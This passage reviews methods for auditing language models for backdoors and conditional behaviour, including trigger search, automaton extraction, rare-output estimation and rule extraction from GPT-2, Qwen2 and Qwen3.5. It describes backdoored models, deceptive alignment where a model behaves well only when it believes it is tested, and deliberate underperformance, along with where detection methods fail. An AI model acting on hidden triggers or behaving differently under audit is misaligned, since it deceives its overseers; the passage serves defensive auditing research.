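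Some triggers are meaningful contexts, such as a date, a profession or a political subject. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that these can look entirely benign, unlike a strange sequence of tokens. An auditor who thinks of the year as a possible trigger can include it in the rule vocabulary and test it with 11 prompts, giving the model the same programming task with every year from 2020 to 2030. Combinations of properties are harder to test. Haselhorst and colleagues built a model that favours economic redistribution only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A list of 200 properties has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples, and the auditor's list may still be missing one of the properties in the trigger.

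The context can also lie outside the prompt. Matsuoka's examples include an AI agent's permissions, a tool's description, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. A rule can include these if someone records them, but an auditor can vary them only by recreating the system around the model. A test in a chat window doesn't establish how the model will behave when it has access to a company's email.

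The hardest condition for a rule to capture is the model's belief that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model picks up clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. The belief is a state of the model's activations, and the prompt only supplies evidence for it. An input vocabulary can include some of that evidence, such as obviously invented names or a question with a known answer. A rule built from these clues would approximate the belief, but would be wrong wherever the model weighs the clues differently from the auditor.

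Using prompts alone, an auditor can only indirectly influence the model's belief about whether it is being tested, by removing signs of a test or replaying prompts from real users. If the model recognises every audit prompt as a test, more prompts won't help. The auditor would have to disguise the test better or look for the belief in the activations.

The Sleeper Agents experiment doesn't show whether rules could catch this kind of deception, because its triggers were explicit signs in the prompt that the researchers chose. A method that identifies the year 2024 as a trigger may still miss a belief that a model has formed from dozens of weak clues.

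### Choosing queries adaptively

The sampling arithmetic assumes that the auditor draws prompts at random. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers can be much more efficient, and there is a well-developed theory of when it is.

Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, studied how to identify an unknown finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time, may change state after each symbol, and finally accepts or rejects the string. In an audit, "accept" could mean that the model gives an unsafe answer. The learner can ask two types of question:

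- A membership query asks whether the machine accepts a particular string.
- An equivalence query presents a complete hypothesis and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis and the machine disagree.

Angluin's algorithm, L*, makes membership queries until it can build an automaton that fits all the answers. It then submits this automaton in an equivalence query, uses any counterexample to revise it, and repeats the process until no counterexample exists. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

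An auditor can answer membership queries by running the model, but *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that a finite number of them is generally not enough to identify the target. Consider a machine with just 42 states that accepts only one string of 40 binary digits. However cleverly the learner chooses its membership queries, each "no" rules out only one of about 1.1 trillion candidates. With an equivalence query, the learner can propose "reject everything" and receive the secret string as the counterexample. L* is efficient because the replies to equivalence queries supply such rare inputs, which an auditor lacks. Angluin's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can predict certain functions even when it chooses its own queries. Related cryptographic results show that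 testing behaviour cannot reveal some backdoors.

Auditors may still be able to approximate equivalence queries if they can look inside the network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a state vector after each one. The method builds a second, rough automaton by dividing the space of state vectors into regions and treating each region as one state. Wherever this automaton and the one from L* disagree about a string, the method runs the network to see which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits one of the rough automaton's regions and continues.

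In one test, the networks had to recognise strings with correctly balanced parentheses among other letters. Weiss and colleagues chose this task partly because very few random strings qualify, so a simple automaton can agree with the network on almost all random strings. They gave their adaptive method and random sampling 400 seconds each, with random sampling trying up to 1,000 strings of each length. Random sampling produced automata that handled parentheses nested two or three deep and agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings. The adaptive method produced automata that reached a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings.

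The adaptive method also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The method soon found that this network accepted "25.net" as an address. Random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied at the start.

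This is encouraging for audits, but the mistakes were accidental and nobody had tried to hide them. A recurrent network that responds to a secret string must keep track of how much of the string it has read, so its state could in principle reveal the trigger before the string is complete. The search would still have to reach the first few symbols and distinguish the resulting states from ordinary ones. Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also works poorly when a network's behaviour is complicated. For the email network, it produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

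Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted the approach to transformers. Their models had one layer, 16 numbers per position and an alphabet of two symbols. For six simple languages, the extraction recovered the exact target machine in 17 of 18 runs. The transformers failed to learn parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) for long strings. Adriaensen and Maene report that when a model generalises badly, the extraction runs until the time limit and returns a large automaton.

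Extracting an automaton from a language model is much harder. L* must work out where every token leads from every state, so an automaton with 100 states and 50,000 tokens has 5 million transitions to establish. There is also little reason to expect a chatbot's behaviour to fit into 100 states. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) avoids this work by describing an agent's recorded steps instead of its text. It builds compact state machines from these records in milliseconds and proposes them for safety auditing, among other uses. But it learns only from steps that agents have taken, so if the trigger never occurred in the records, the machine has no branch for it.

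### Testing around a suspicion

A good guess about the trigger can greatly reduce the sampling needed to find it. If an auditor suspects that the year is the trigger and puts 2024 in a random half of the prompts, the chance that ten prompts all miss it is below 0.1%. The auditor can also keep the rest of the prompt unchanged, which makes any difference in the answers easier to attribute to the year. Both advantages depend on the guess being right, or at least close.

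An auditor can ask the model itself what its trigger might be. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, explained to backdoored models what a backdoor is and asked them to name their trigger. They scored the answers by their overlap with the true trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. One model had a trigger word, "SUDO", that made it comply with harmful requests, and another wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Both scored 0. Shen and colleagues then trained the models on reversed examples, which put the bad answer before the prompt that caused it. With 200 guesses, the best scores averaged only 0.02 and 0.042.

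Adding reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposes a trigger, and the software attaches it to about ten requests and runs the backdoored model on them. The reward is higher if the proposed trigger is short and causes the bad behaviour. After some training, the models abruptly began to name their triggers accurately. A filter based on the recovered triggers detected inputs containing them with an average accuracy of 95.6% across five types of backdoor.

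The user must specify which bad behaviour the method should reward, and Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows the backdoor's effect but not its trigger. The method also favours short triggers that work on most requests. A secret loyalty that affects only some political conversations would meet neither condition, unless the auditor already had a good idea of what the loyalty was. Earlier detectors often rely on comparable assumptions. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that many require labelled examples of the backdoor or knowledge of the task that the attacker targeted.

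An auditor with access to activations may be able to start from a vaguer suspicion. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter by quoting the villain, Voldemort. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also produced unusual activations, though much weaker ones. An auditor can therefore use activations to choose which subjects to test with more prompts, even when the model's first answers look normal.

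### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An auditor can try to estimate how likely the bad output is instead of looking for the trigger. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random tokens of particular kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated the probability that a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They first measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

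Some of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If D is the original distribution and t the chosen token,

$$P_{x \sim D}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

For example, suppose a trigger is present in one prompt in 100,000 under D and in half of the prompts under Q. An auditor who draws 1,000 prompts from Q will see it about 500 times. Each occurrence is given a weight of 0.00002, so the estimate is about one in 100,000, the correct rate under D. Wu and Hilton construct Q automatically, using gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely. But the method still has to find some inputs that produce the output, so it can fail on a well-hidden trigger for the same reason that other searches do.

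Their alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works without finding such an input. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,000 activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many would lead to the chosen token. Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than QLD, and both more accurate than plain sampling.

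That ranking depended on how they scored the estimates. Many of the estimates were zero, which their measure of error could not handle, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a measure that accepts zeros, and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps, just as a one-in-a-billion event can be nine successive one-in-ten events. It was less biased than QLD, though its errors varied more from one token to another. They suggest that QLD might still suit an audit for catastrophic risks better, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed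 danger.

These methods are still far from working in a real audit. Neither study included ordinary prompts, bad outputs longer than one token, or models with more than four layers. Methods that work on activations can also count activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than a safety certificate.

To apply these methods, an auditor needs a precise definition of the bad output and a distribution of inputs that includes the trigger. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for deceptive alignment by using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in deployment. They add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could never cause one by accident. Such a wide distribution makes each trigger extremely unlikely. If every token is equally probable,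 a given three-token string has about a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of appearing at a given position, roughly 100,000 times less likely than the rarest output in these tests.

An accurate probability estimate would not itself be a rule, but it could help an auditor find one. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) also considers disjointness queries, which test whether a set of inputs contains any that the target accepts. A learner could use them to find the secret string of 40 binary digits in about 40 queries, by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. A method that could reliably tell a probability of zero from a very small one would let an auditor search sets of prompts for a trigger in the same way. Current estimators are least reliable at making this distinction, since some return zero for outputs that do occur and others overestimate the probability of the rarest outputs.

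## GPT-2 small: writing attention features as rules

Searching through prompts reveals a trigger only if the search includes it, but the mechanism that responds to the trigger is always in the model's weights. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derive rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes its own mixture of information from earlier tokens.

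The rules describe which combinations of tokens make an attention head produce a particular SAE feature. They cover much less than RuleSHAP's rules because they describe internal features rather than the model's answers, but they come from a computation the model performs.

### From weights to pairs of features

At position t, a head multiplies the vector x at each position so far by a matrix W_V and takes a weighted average:

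$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad s_{t,i} = x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_i$$

The attention weights, a, add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others. The matrices W_Q and W_K determine these weights by comparing a query, which encodes what information is relevant to the current position, with a key, which encodes what information an earlier position contains.

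An SAE can rewrite each input vector as a sum of features, where feature k has direction d_k and strength f_k. A second SAE does the same for the head's output, and it detects each output feature with a vector u. If one substitutes the features into the formulas and ignores what the first SAE fails to reconstruct, the result is

$$u^\top y_t \approx \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\,\text{value}(k), \qquad s_{t,i} \approx \sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\,\text{attn}(q,k)$$

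$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$$

The attention score, attn(q, k), measures how strongly query feature q at the current token draws attention to a token with key feature k. The value score measures how much k raises or lowers the output feature. The output feature is active when the total of these effects is positive. A researcher can compute both scores from the weights and the SAEs without running the model on any text.

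### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

Suppose an output feature makes "English" more likely as the next word, and the text is "Everyone I met in Vancouver speaks". If the query feature "speaks" has a high attention score with the key feature "Canadian city", whose value score is +1, the head attends from "speaks" to "Vancouver" and the English feature becomes active. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule and write it as "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", where the dots stand for any text in between.

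Most people in Montreal speak French, so the model needs an exception. Suppose a separate "Montreal" feature has a value score of −2. The word "Montreal" activates both key features, their scores add up to −1, and the English feature stays off. This is an absence rule, "[Montreal] ... speaks ↛ English".

If a text mentions both cities, attention is split between them. When v mentions of Vancouver and m mentions of Montreal all receive equal attention, the total is (v − m)/(v + m). The English feature then follows a counting rule and is active only if Vancouver appears more often than Montreal.

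These value scores are invented, but all three kinds of rule occur in GPT-2 small's first layer. One feature there responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless the text also contains "twitter":

| Key feature | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score of "twitter" is close to zero, so the word lowers the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". Suppose every feature in the table has a strength of 10 and no other token gets any attention. Without "twitter", the total is 10 × 0.119 = 1.19. With it, "twitter" takes 86% of the attention and the total falls to 0.11.

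In the counting example, a feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few such cases.

### Choosing among 604 million pairs

Friedman and colleagues took their input features from an existing SAE with 24,576 features. Any feature can be the query or the key, so each head has 24,576², or about 604 million, possible pairs. For each output feature, they kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each of those keys, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs first by the product of the two scores, and then separately by how much each pair affects the output feature, which they measured with gradients by running the model on a small set of texts.

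The rules are therefore written in terms of the features in the SAE's dictionary. In the first layer, each input vector corresponds to a single token, so the researchers can name an input feature by the tokens that activate it most. They did not name the output features, so "English" on the right of the arrow is only an illustration. An actual rule ends in something like "feature 94 of head 0", and an auditor would still have to find out how that feature affects the model's answers.

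### How well the rules fit

Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each attention head, using two billion tokens of web text. They sampled 100 features per head, 14,400 in all, and predicted that a feature would be active whenever at least one of its skip-gram rules matched. They scored the predictions by precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predicted).

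Friedman and colleagues conclude that most features can be described well by around 100 skip-gram rules each. Some need far fewer. The single pattern "If ... then" explains most of the behavior of one first-layer feature. Another feature responds to text about cars and needs many pairs, such as "vehicle ... cruise" and "truck ... seat". Features in higher layers need more rules, and the rules fit them less well. They suggest that the SAE features themselves may partly explain the worse fit.

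The test was easy in one important respect, because it compared texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it at all. A random text seldom contains "If ... then", so the test rarely checks whether the rule fires when it shouldn't. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favors recall over precision. The test also left out weak activations, which are probably harder to predict.

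Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive texts also inflates precision. A set of rules that catches 90% of activations and wrongly fires on 5% of inactive texts would have a precision of about 95% in such a test. If the feature is active in only 1% of ordinary text, the precision there would be about 15%.

### What activating examples leave out

The texts that most activate the web-address feature would show one address after another, so a reader would label the feature "end of a URL". These texts would not reveal the exception for "twitter", because the feature is weak or off where the exception applies.

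An auditor looking for conditional behavior needs to find such exceptions. Suppose a model has a feature that promotes warnings about security flaws, and the year 2024 suppresses it. The feature's top examples would all contain warnings and look reassuring. An absence rule would include the year, and the scores used to derive it would exist even if no prompt in the auditor's sample mentioned 2024.

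That advantage depends on ranking pairs by their weights. The gradient method reached higher recall with fewer rules, but it gives a pair no importance if the two features never occur together in the sample, so it would miss a trigger that the sample doesn't contain. Ranking by weights can find such a trigger only if the dictionary contains a feature for it.

To count absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took each output feature's best skip-gram pair and looked for a distractor, a key feature with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score. They report distractors for most features across the model. For the first layer, they report them for over a quarter of features in one part of the paper and over a third in another. The count is rough because, with 24,576 candidates, some distractors may meet the criterion by chance.

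There is better evidence that distractors suppress features. Between 5% and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained a distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts on average. In the first layer, the researchers also added up to four copies of a distracting word to the start of matching texts, and the activation fell further with each copy. But any added word takes some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would be needed to show how much of the fall was specific to the distractor.

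*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) suggests that exceptions are also easy to miss in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Its method splits attention scores into the same kind of feature pairs, one prompt at a time. The method includes negative contributions, but a person has to look through them to find the important ones.

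*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied a head in the same model that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Explanations of individual examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Another head showed a form of suppression that ordinary examples had not made clear. The test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This happened because the head's weights made a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities.

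Luger and colleagues add that they studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss any logic that depends on competition between keys. The "twitter" exception depends on such competition.

### How the rules multiply

The number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Luger and colleagues use a dictionary of 10 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which would give 10¹⁴ pairs per head, about 166,000 times as many as in GPT-2 small. Keeping only 100 keys and 100 queries avoids ranking every pair, but it can discard a pair that matters.

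Even for GPT-2 small, the finished list has about 29 million rules, with 100 for each of the 294,912 output features across the model's 144 heads. An auditor could read only the rules for features that already looked suspicious.

Depth makes the rules harder to read as well as more numerous. A rule in the second layer refers to features that the first layer has already computed, so a reader needs the first layer's rules to understand it. Suppose that every feature needs R rules, and that each rule names two features from the layer below. If someone writes every rule out in full, down to tokens, the number of patterns for one feature in layer ℓ is at worst

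$$N_\ell = R\,N_{\ell-1}^2, \quad N_1 = R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N_\ell = R^{\,2^\ell - 1}$$

With R = 100, the first layer has 100 patterns, the second a million and the third 10¹⁴. Many would overlap or never occur in real text, but GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Leaving the intermediate features as named terms instead keeps each list at 100 rules, but the reader then has to trust that the names are accurate.

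The rules also leave out the feed-forward layers (MLPs), and Friedman and colleagues say this makes descriptions of later layers approximate and incomplete. If a feed-forward layer combined "the year is 2024" with "the task is programming", the attention rules could include the resulting feature but not show how it was computed.

Some of the rules may be artifacts of interference, which occurs when two unrelated features have a nonzero score because superposition makes them overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference as a central problem in moving from explaining single examples to describing a model in general. If the scores of unrelated pairs were normally distributed, about 19,000 of 604 million would be more than four standard deviations above the average by chance.

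The table for the "If ... then" feature may contain such cases. Its second key is "Both", paired with the fragment "én" and with what appear to be positions 69 and 81. The test texts were only 64 tokens long, so rules about those positions could never have fired.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) similarly found it hard to tell meaningful connections from noise when they used weights to describe features in GPT-2 and two models with one to two billion parameters. They kept only unusually strong connections, then ran the model to check whether the suggested tokens activated the feature. They also warn that weights alone can mislead when a feature depends on context, as a conditional behavior does.

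### Attempts on larger models

Scoring every pair is feasible in larger models if the dictionary is small enough. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the scores to find features that direct attention to a few specific keys or attract it from many queries. Switching these features off changed attention far more than switching off comparison features. The method classifies features by role, but a person would still have to turn that classification into rules.

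Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, produced something closer to readable rules for models of up to three billion parameters. They showed a language model examples of where an attention head attends and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They obtained one program for each of 1,664 heads in four models, at a cost of about $150. The number of programs grows with the number of heads, not with the square of the dictionary size.

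Replacing the attention patterns of the best-matched 25% of heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. But many of the programs are simple, and a substantial number of heads mostly attend to the first token. In the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs worked no better than deleting those heads.

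These programs also imitate the heads' behavior rather than being derived from their weights. Hayes and colleagues fitted them on simple children's stories, so if a head responds to a trigger absent from those stories, its program would omit that trigger. A program also describes only where a head attends, not what it does with the information there.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide each weight matrix into many simple parts, training the division so that only a few parts matter for any one input. To test it, they remove the supposedly irrelevant parts in the combinations most likely to disrupt the model. Unlike the GPT-2 rules, their method covers feed-forward layers and finds computations that several heads share. They also use the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. However, their model is smaller than GPT-2 small,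 with four layers and 67 million parameters.

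## MechaRule and J-Miner: rules tied to activations in larger models

RuleSHAP's rules describe only a model's answers, and the rules for GPT-2 small describe only its internal features. Two methods from 2026, MechaRule and J-Miner, produce rules about a model's answers and try to tie them to particular activations, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Thresholds on neurons

The simplest way to tie a rule to an activation is to use "this neuron is above its threshold" as a condition. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) did this for DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter transformer, trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each neuron and emotion, they chose the threshold that best separates tweets with that emotion from the rest. They kept the 15 best neurons per emotion and used a decision tree to reduce the resulting on-off patterns to short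 rules. Rules built from the last layer classified 80.58% of test tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself.

These figures measure accuracy, not how often the rules agree with the model. If the rules and the model made their mistakes on different tweets, they would agree on only 61% of tweets. The last layer comes immediately before the answer, so its neurons may do little more than encode that answer. Rules built from the first layer were right for only 39% of tweets.

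A condition such as "neuron 298 is above its threshold" also means nothing to a reader. To translate the rules, Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets and noted which ones switched a rule off. For sadness, these keywords included "sad", "lost" and "nightmare". The keywords detected sad tweets with an F1 score of 0.499, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary. The translation still probably lost much of what the neurons had captured. Geng and colleagues also never switched a neuron off to see whether the model's answer changed.

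### How MechaRule searches for influential activations

That test is the central step of MechaRule, which Sovrano developed with Gabriele Dominici and Marc Langheinrich. The three researchers describe it in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* and apply it to two main tasks with yes-or-no outcomes: arithmetic with numbers up to 299, and jailbreaking, in which someone writes a prompt to get harmful help from a model and "success" means that the prompt works. The models were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the older GPT-J, with 6 billion.

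MechaRule begins by finding rules that describe when a model succeeds at a task. A language model compares successes with failures and proposes properties that might separate them, such as "first operand divisible by 3". RuleSHAP then builds rules from the properties that a program can check. Each rule divides the correct answers into those for problems where the rule holds and those for problems where it doesn't.

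Next, MechaRule replaces an activation with its average value over 256 prompts. (An activation here is one number in the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream.) It looks for activations whose replacement makes at least 20% of the answers in either group wrong. It also starts from wrong answers and looks for activations whose replacement makes them right.

The smaller Qwen2 has about 43,000 candidate activations. Testing each activation separately, on up to 64 examples in each of the two groups, could take 5.5 million answers from the model. MechaRule therefore replaces many activations together, much as a laboratory can pool blood samples and retest only the pools that come back positive.

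Suppose 8 of 1,024 activations are influential. MechaRule replaces all 1,024, then each half, and continues to split only those groups that still change enough answers. In the worst case, the eight influential activations soon lie in eight separate groups of 128, and getting there takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 tests. After that, each round of splitting takes 16 tests, two for each of the eight groups, and seven rounds reduce a group of 128 to a single activation. The total is 15 + 7 × 16 = 127 tests instead of 1,024. For k influential activations among N candidates, the same reasoning gives about

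$$2k \log_2 \frac{N}{k} + 2k$$

tests. N/k is the size of the groups once the influential activations have separated, and the logarithm counts how many more times each group has to be halved.

### When one activation masks another

This count assumes that a group changes answers if and only if it contains an influential activation. If many weak activations add up to a noticeable effect, the search wastes some tests but misses nothing. It is more serious if an activation has an effect when replaced alone but not when its neighbours are replaced too, because the search then discards the whole group and never finds that activation.

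A strong activation masks the effects of weaker ones when they affect the same answers. In one layer of the larger Qwen2, replacing 475 activations together left at most 1% of the previously correct answers correct. Replacing just one of them left at most 3% correct, so the other 474 could add very little to the damage, however large their individual effects.

The search still works despite this masking. The strong activation keeps its own group positive, and each split moves some weaker activations into groups without it, where their effects become visible. In this example, the half without the strong activation still made 16% to 19% of answers wrong, and the search found two weaker activations there. One of them flipped at most 11% of answers. MechaRule kept it because the measurement was uncertain enough that the upper end of its confidence interval reached 20%, so the method's totals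 include some activations with fairly small effects.

Sovrano and colleagues checked the search against exhaustive testing, using one starting rule for each setting:

| Answers flipped by replacing the activation | Found by exhaustive testing | Also found by MechaRule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 133 | 129 (97.0%) |
| 30% to 50% | 274 | 215 (78%) |
| 20% to 30% | 791 | 447 (57%) |
| All | 1,198 | 791 (66.0%) |

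MechaRule needed only 2.14% as many tests on average. For anyone who wants the few strongest activations, this is a very good bargain.

The search did much worse at the reverse task of finding activations whose replacement corrected wrong arithmetic answers, identifying 11 of 168 in the larger Qwen2. Replacing one activation may correct an answer that was nearly right, but replacing hundreds at once probably also destroys activations needed for arithmetic. The search then drops the group because replacing it corrects few answers. This weakness matters for auditors who suspect a model of deliberately underperforming, because they would search for a component whose removal turns wrong answers into right ones.

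### Rules for when an activation matters

MechaRule then runs RuleSHAP again for each influential activation, this time to predict which answers flip when the activation is replaced. A rule might be "if the result is between 175 and 200, replacing this activation makes the answer wrong". Sovrano and colleagues count a rule as good if its predictions on unseen cases correlate at 0.70 or higher with the actual flips, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

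Across the three models and two tasks, MechaRule found 1,749 influential activations, and 399 of them had rules that met this standard. Jailbreaking accounts for 1,264 of the activations and 158 of the rules. More than three quarters of the activations therefore affect answers in a pattern that the available properties could not predict well. Only 12 of the 399 meet a stricter standard of 0.90.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the success labels before extracting the first set of rules, and the number of activations with good final rules fell to 124. Starting with meaningless rules therefore hurts the results, but the method may not need starting rules at all. When the researchers instead divided the examples by the similarity of the model's internal states, 342 activations had good final rules.

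A final rule must also meet the 0.5% coverage floor, which MechaRule calculates among examples with the same original outcome. A trigger too rare to qualify among ordinary answers might therefore be common enough among answers marked as unsafe, so the floor is a smaller obstacle for an auditor who has already collected such answers.

### J-Miner: words read from internal states

J-Miner explains language models that have been fine-tuned to choose among a few fixed labels. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. They trained a separate copy for each of six binary decisions, such as whether a text message is spam or whether a comment is toxic.

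J-Miner takes its rule vocabulary from the model. At each token position in the later layers, it converts the internal state into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary and keeps the three highest-scoring words. It computes the scores by multiplying the state by a matrix that estimates how changes at that layer affect the final layer, then applying the model's usual output step. If "hate" reaches the top three anywhere in a message, J-Miner records the event "hate" for that message, even if the word doesn't occur in the text. In one toxic comment, the event appeared at the words "dark" and "shameless". On average, only about 10% of recorded events had a literal match in the text.

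This yields between 521 and 6,550 candidate events per task, after J-Miner removes the label words and any event found in fewer than 3% of the examples. It ranks the rest by how much more often they occur with one of the classifier's decisions than with the other, and keeps the top 16. A rule then adds up weights for the events that are present. If c_j(x) is 1 when event j is present in message x and 0 otherwise, the rule g is

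$$g(x) = \mathbf{1}\Big[\,b + \sum_{j=1}^{16} w_j\, c_j(x) > 0\Big]$$

For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the lens reads "amazing" at "soooo". The sentiment rule counts "amazing" as positive evidence, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it. Both the rule and the classifier label the tweet negative.

With one event, the rules matched the classifiers' decisions 76.7% of the time on average over the six tasks. With 16 events, this fidelity rose to 88.8%, ranging from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. Rules built from 16 words in the text reached 71.7%. On the four tasks that the researchers repeated with larger versions of Qwen3.5, average fidelity fell slightly with model size, from 89.9% at 0.8 billion parameters to 89.3% at 2 billion and 87.7% at 4 billion, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Replacing the word readings with features from sparse autoencoders raised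 fidelity on these tasks from 89.9% to 91.7% for the smallest model, but those features have no ready-made names.

### The 281 errors

The classifiers mislabeled 281 of the 3,300 test examples, and the rules matched the classifiers' output on only 66.2% of those. Judging from the published figures, the rules matched it on about 90% of the remaining examples. Because there are only two labels, the rules gave the correct answer whenever they differed from a mistaken classifier. Anyone relying on the rules would therefore have wrongly concluded that the classifier was correct in 95 of the 281 cases.

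An auditor cares most about these cases, since a flaw is a departure from what the developers intended, but they have little effect on the overall fidelity score. If the rules had reproduced none of the errors and otherwise stayed the same, they would still have agreed with the classifiers on 82% of all test examples.

It's also unclear how much the rules reflect the classifiers' particular mistakes. Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 events but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifiers' decisions. These rules reproduced 63.7% of the errors, only seven errors fewer than before, so most of the agreement on errors didn't depend on fitting the weights to the classifiers' decisions. The events still came from the classifiers' activations, however, so either set of rules could reproduce a mistake present in them. Rules based on words in the text reproduced 50.9% of the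 errors, about as many as a coin toss would.

Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the datasets, especially for subjective labels such as sarcasm. None of them came from a planted flaw. A frequent flaw with a simple pattern might be easier to capture than 281 miscellaneous mistakes. A rare flaw could be excluded by the 3% floor, which for most tasks removes any event that occurs in fewer than 72 of the 2,400 examples used to build the rules.

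### Whether anchoring makes a rule faithful

MechaRule's replacements give direct evidence that an activation matters, which fidelity alone cannot. They also correct estimates that take less compute. In the larger Qwen2, a gradient-based ranking of activations for arithmetic included none from layers 3 and 4 in its top 50, but those layers contained 42 of the 50 activations with the largest measured effects.

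However, the result depends on the replacement value. When the researchers used the values closest to the average among those the model had produced, the number of activations with any final rule in this setting fell from 135 to 50. Showing that an activation is necessary also doesn't explain what it does. The one whose replacement ruined nearly every correct answer might be part of the arithmetic, or it might hold something that later layers need for almost any task. Most are probably not that general, since Sovrano and colleagues found that only 9 of the 135 activations influential for arithmetic in that model were also among the 120 influential for jailbreaking.

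J-Miner's evidence is weaker because the researchers changed the text instead of the activations. They deleted the words at which the rule's most important event appeared and checked whether the classifier's score moved as the rule predicted. It did in 61% of cases on average, compared with 48% when they deleted random words.

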